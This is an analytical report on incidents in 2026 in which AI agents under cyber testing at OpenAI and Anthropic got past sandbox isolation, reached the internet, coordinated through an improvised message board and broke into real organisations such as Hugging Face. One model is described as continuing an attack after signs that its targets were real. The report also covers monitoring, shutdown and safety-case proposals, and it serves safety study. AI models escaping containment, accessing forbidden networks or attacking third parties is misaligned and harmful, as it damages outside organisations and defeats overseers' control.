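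According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. But the package service, which connected to both the sandbox and the internet, had flaws that nobody knew about, and agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The barrier was in place, but it depended on the security of the package service, which was not secure enough for these models.

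OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. It writes in its technical report that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the package service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, because the rebuilt service still linked the sandbox to the internet and had another flaw that OpenAI did not know about.

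Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received a new alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but says in its technical report only that they could have.

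METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently reviewed how the models behaved. OpenAI itself provided the account of the containment failure, but had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate the key findings.

OpenAI then disabled ExploitGym and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new design in which compromising one task or supporting service should not be enough to give a model internet access. Many tasks stayed paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met the new standard.

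### Two misconfigurations

Anthropic's failure was simpler because the models had no barrier to overcome. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run tests for AI developers, provided exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic intended the exercises to have no internet access and said so in the model's instructions. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines had access without either company knowing, as Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

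Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 past test runs and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day, it had identified six runs, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the access.

A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six, but trying to open a website from an affected machine would have revealed the fault immediately.

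The open connection also made the fictional company's name matter, which it would not have done in a sealed network. In the exercise that did the most damage, the name matched the address of a real website, and the model attacked the real company.

Anthropic said it would extend its continuous monitoring of test records, improve its investigation tools and check its suppliers more rigorously. At the end of July, it was discussing an independent review with METR.

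OpenAI had removed live internet access for its most advanced models during training, but on 20 September one of them used a misconfigured network setting to get limited access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

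Misconfigurations and inadequate barriers need different checks. Comparing the live network with its specification could have revealed both misconfigurations. OpenAI's July environment might have matched its specification, and the most likely way to expose its weakness was to attack it with something as capable as the tested models.

OpenAI later used its own attacking agents to test the few connections it had kept after July for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Both statements can be true,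 but the second is about isolation and monitoring together, and isolation alone had failed the test. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws and tightened the network restrictions.

### What isolation has to do when other safeguards are off

Both companies had deliberately switched off the classifiers that protect their released models. They had a good reason, since a developer that underestimates a model's abilities may release it with safeguards that are too weak. But Anthropic writes that testing without the classifiers "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

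As a hypothetical example, suppose that agents with all their usual safeguards try to attack an outside system in one run in 10,000, and that agents without them try in one run in 100. If isolation stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, an attack gets out in one run in 10 million with the safeguards and one in 100,000 without them. To bring the risk without safeguards back to one in 10 million, isolation would have to be 100 times more reliable, failing only once in 100,000 attempts.

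OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of failing. But a misconfigured connection is open on every run, so the risk depends only on how often the model tries to use it. OpenAI's agents also shared the routes they found, so one success could lead to many.

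Wrongly assuming that a test environment is isolated can also weaken other safeguards. In these incidents, the assumption left the network open and made the models' safety training less effective. Anthropic had kept that training in place, but it had told the models that they had no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. When signs emerged that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 correctly identified the danger, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal prototype, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

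One safeguard was missing for a reason unrelated to the measurement. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and can observe a test without blocking anything, but it had concentrated them on work it considered riskier and did not run them on these tests. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its expanded system, the system raised an alert at a point in the records about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

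That result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using its knowledge of the incident. The September alert is better evidence, since it came during a live run. Even good monitors should be paired with a rule for responding to alerts, because the people who received the June alert let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

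### Measures to compensate for missing safeguards

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes relaxing safeguards only inside an inner sandbox, while an outer boundary stays in force throughout the test. Four measures support this arrangement:

- **Diverse supervisors:** several AI systems or people assess a proposed action before it goes ahead. One might check the agent's permissions while another considers the effect on other agents.
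- **Independent verifier:** a separate check, which the agents cannot alter, establishes whether a restriction really works. Someone repeats it whenever the relevant configuration changes.
- **Silent monitoring:** a one-way channel records what the agents do and gives them no feedback that might teach them to hide it.
- **Coordinated shutdown:** the controls stop the agent and also any programs, scheduled tasks and delegated work it has started.

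An independent verifier would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, and it would also have helped during OpenAI's shutdown. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Lu would let an expected failure continue inside the outer boundary so evaluators could study it, but would stop the test once that boundary was threatened. Under this rule, OpenAI should have stopped ExploitGym in June, when responders found agents using the package service to probe its network.

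The paper proposes a design but does not test it. Lu acknowledges that supervisors may share a blind spot and that a verifier confirms only the conditions it checks. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before July, so a verifier that checked the same conditions might also have approved it.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply to this type of training and not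 to deployment. They cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training:** developers should repair faulty tasks, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment:** they should repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure around them and every service a model could touch.
- **Monitoring:** a live system should detect misbehaviour, alert a person and pause the run automatically if necessary.

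Someone from another team would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to answer it. Each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI would also prepare to pause all related runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

The dissenting report is useful because it makes someone responsible for finding weaknesses. The veto is harder to assess, since the reviewers work for OpenAI and some of them lead its research. The company would give auditors enough access to check the case. That would help if the auditors were independent and examined the live environment as well as the documents.

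### What to check before each run

The incidents suggest which properties a containment argument would have to fix. The following list is an inference from them and not OpenAI's own.

| Property to fix | Check before the run |
|---|---|
| The model has no route to the internet | Try to connect directly and through every available service |
| The list of services the model can reach is complete | Compare the list with the live network |
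| Separate runs cannot communicate | Try to pass a message between them |
| Monitors cover this run | Trigger a harmless alert and confirm that a person receives it |
| Staff can stop all related work | Use the stop control and look for anything still running |
| The model's instructions describe the environment correctly | Compare them with the results of the network checks |
| The barrier has withstood attackers as capable as this model | Compare the model's abilities with those of the attacking models |

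The subject of the task, the tools inside the sandbox and the sandbox's supplier can vary as long as the checks still pass. The last row means that an unchanged barrier can become inadequate when a more capable model arrives.

One validation is not enough, according to OpenAI's technical report, because gaps can appear through human error or when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. But a full human review before every run would be impractical. An OpenAI security engineer, cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), said that thousands of researchers build, modify and test these environments. It might work to automate the quick checks for every run and repeat the large-scale attacks when engineers add a service or train a stronger model.

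OpenAI has adopted some of this. In October, it said that large-scale attacks by its own agents had become part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and testing can proceed. It has also built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's November report, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that completely disconnecting data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI chose a less drastic solution, giving models a stored copy of the web to practise on. It will keep live access closed until better safeguards justify reopening it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those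 safeguards would be. OpenAI has therefore published no criterion for reopening access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model's entire development. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once employees and customers give the model wider access.

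OpenAI has also asked for outside rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for a rule requiring developers to promptly notify organisations if a model under development or test breaks into their systems. By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify how to enforce this.

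A capability threshold would help with a failure like OpenAI's in July, where the barrier was too weak for the models it contained, but it would help less with an open connection. Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The oldest of the three models did the most damage, so developers need to check the isolation of older models too.
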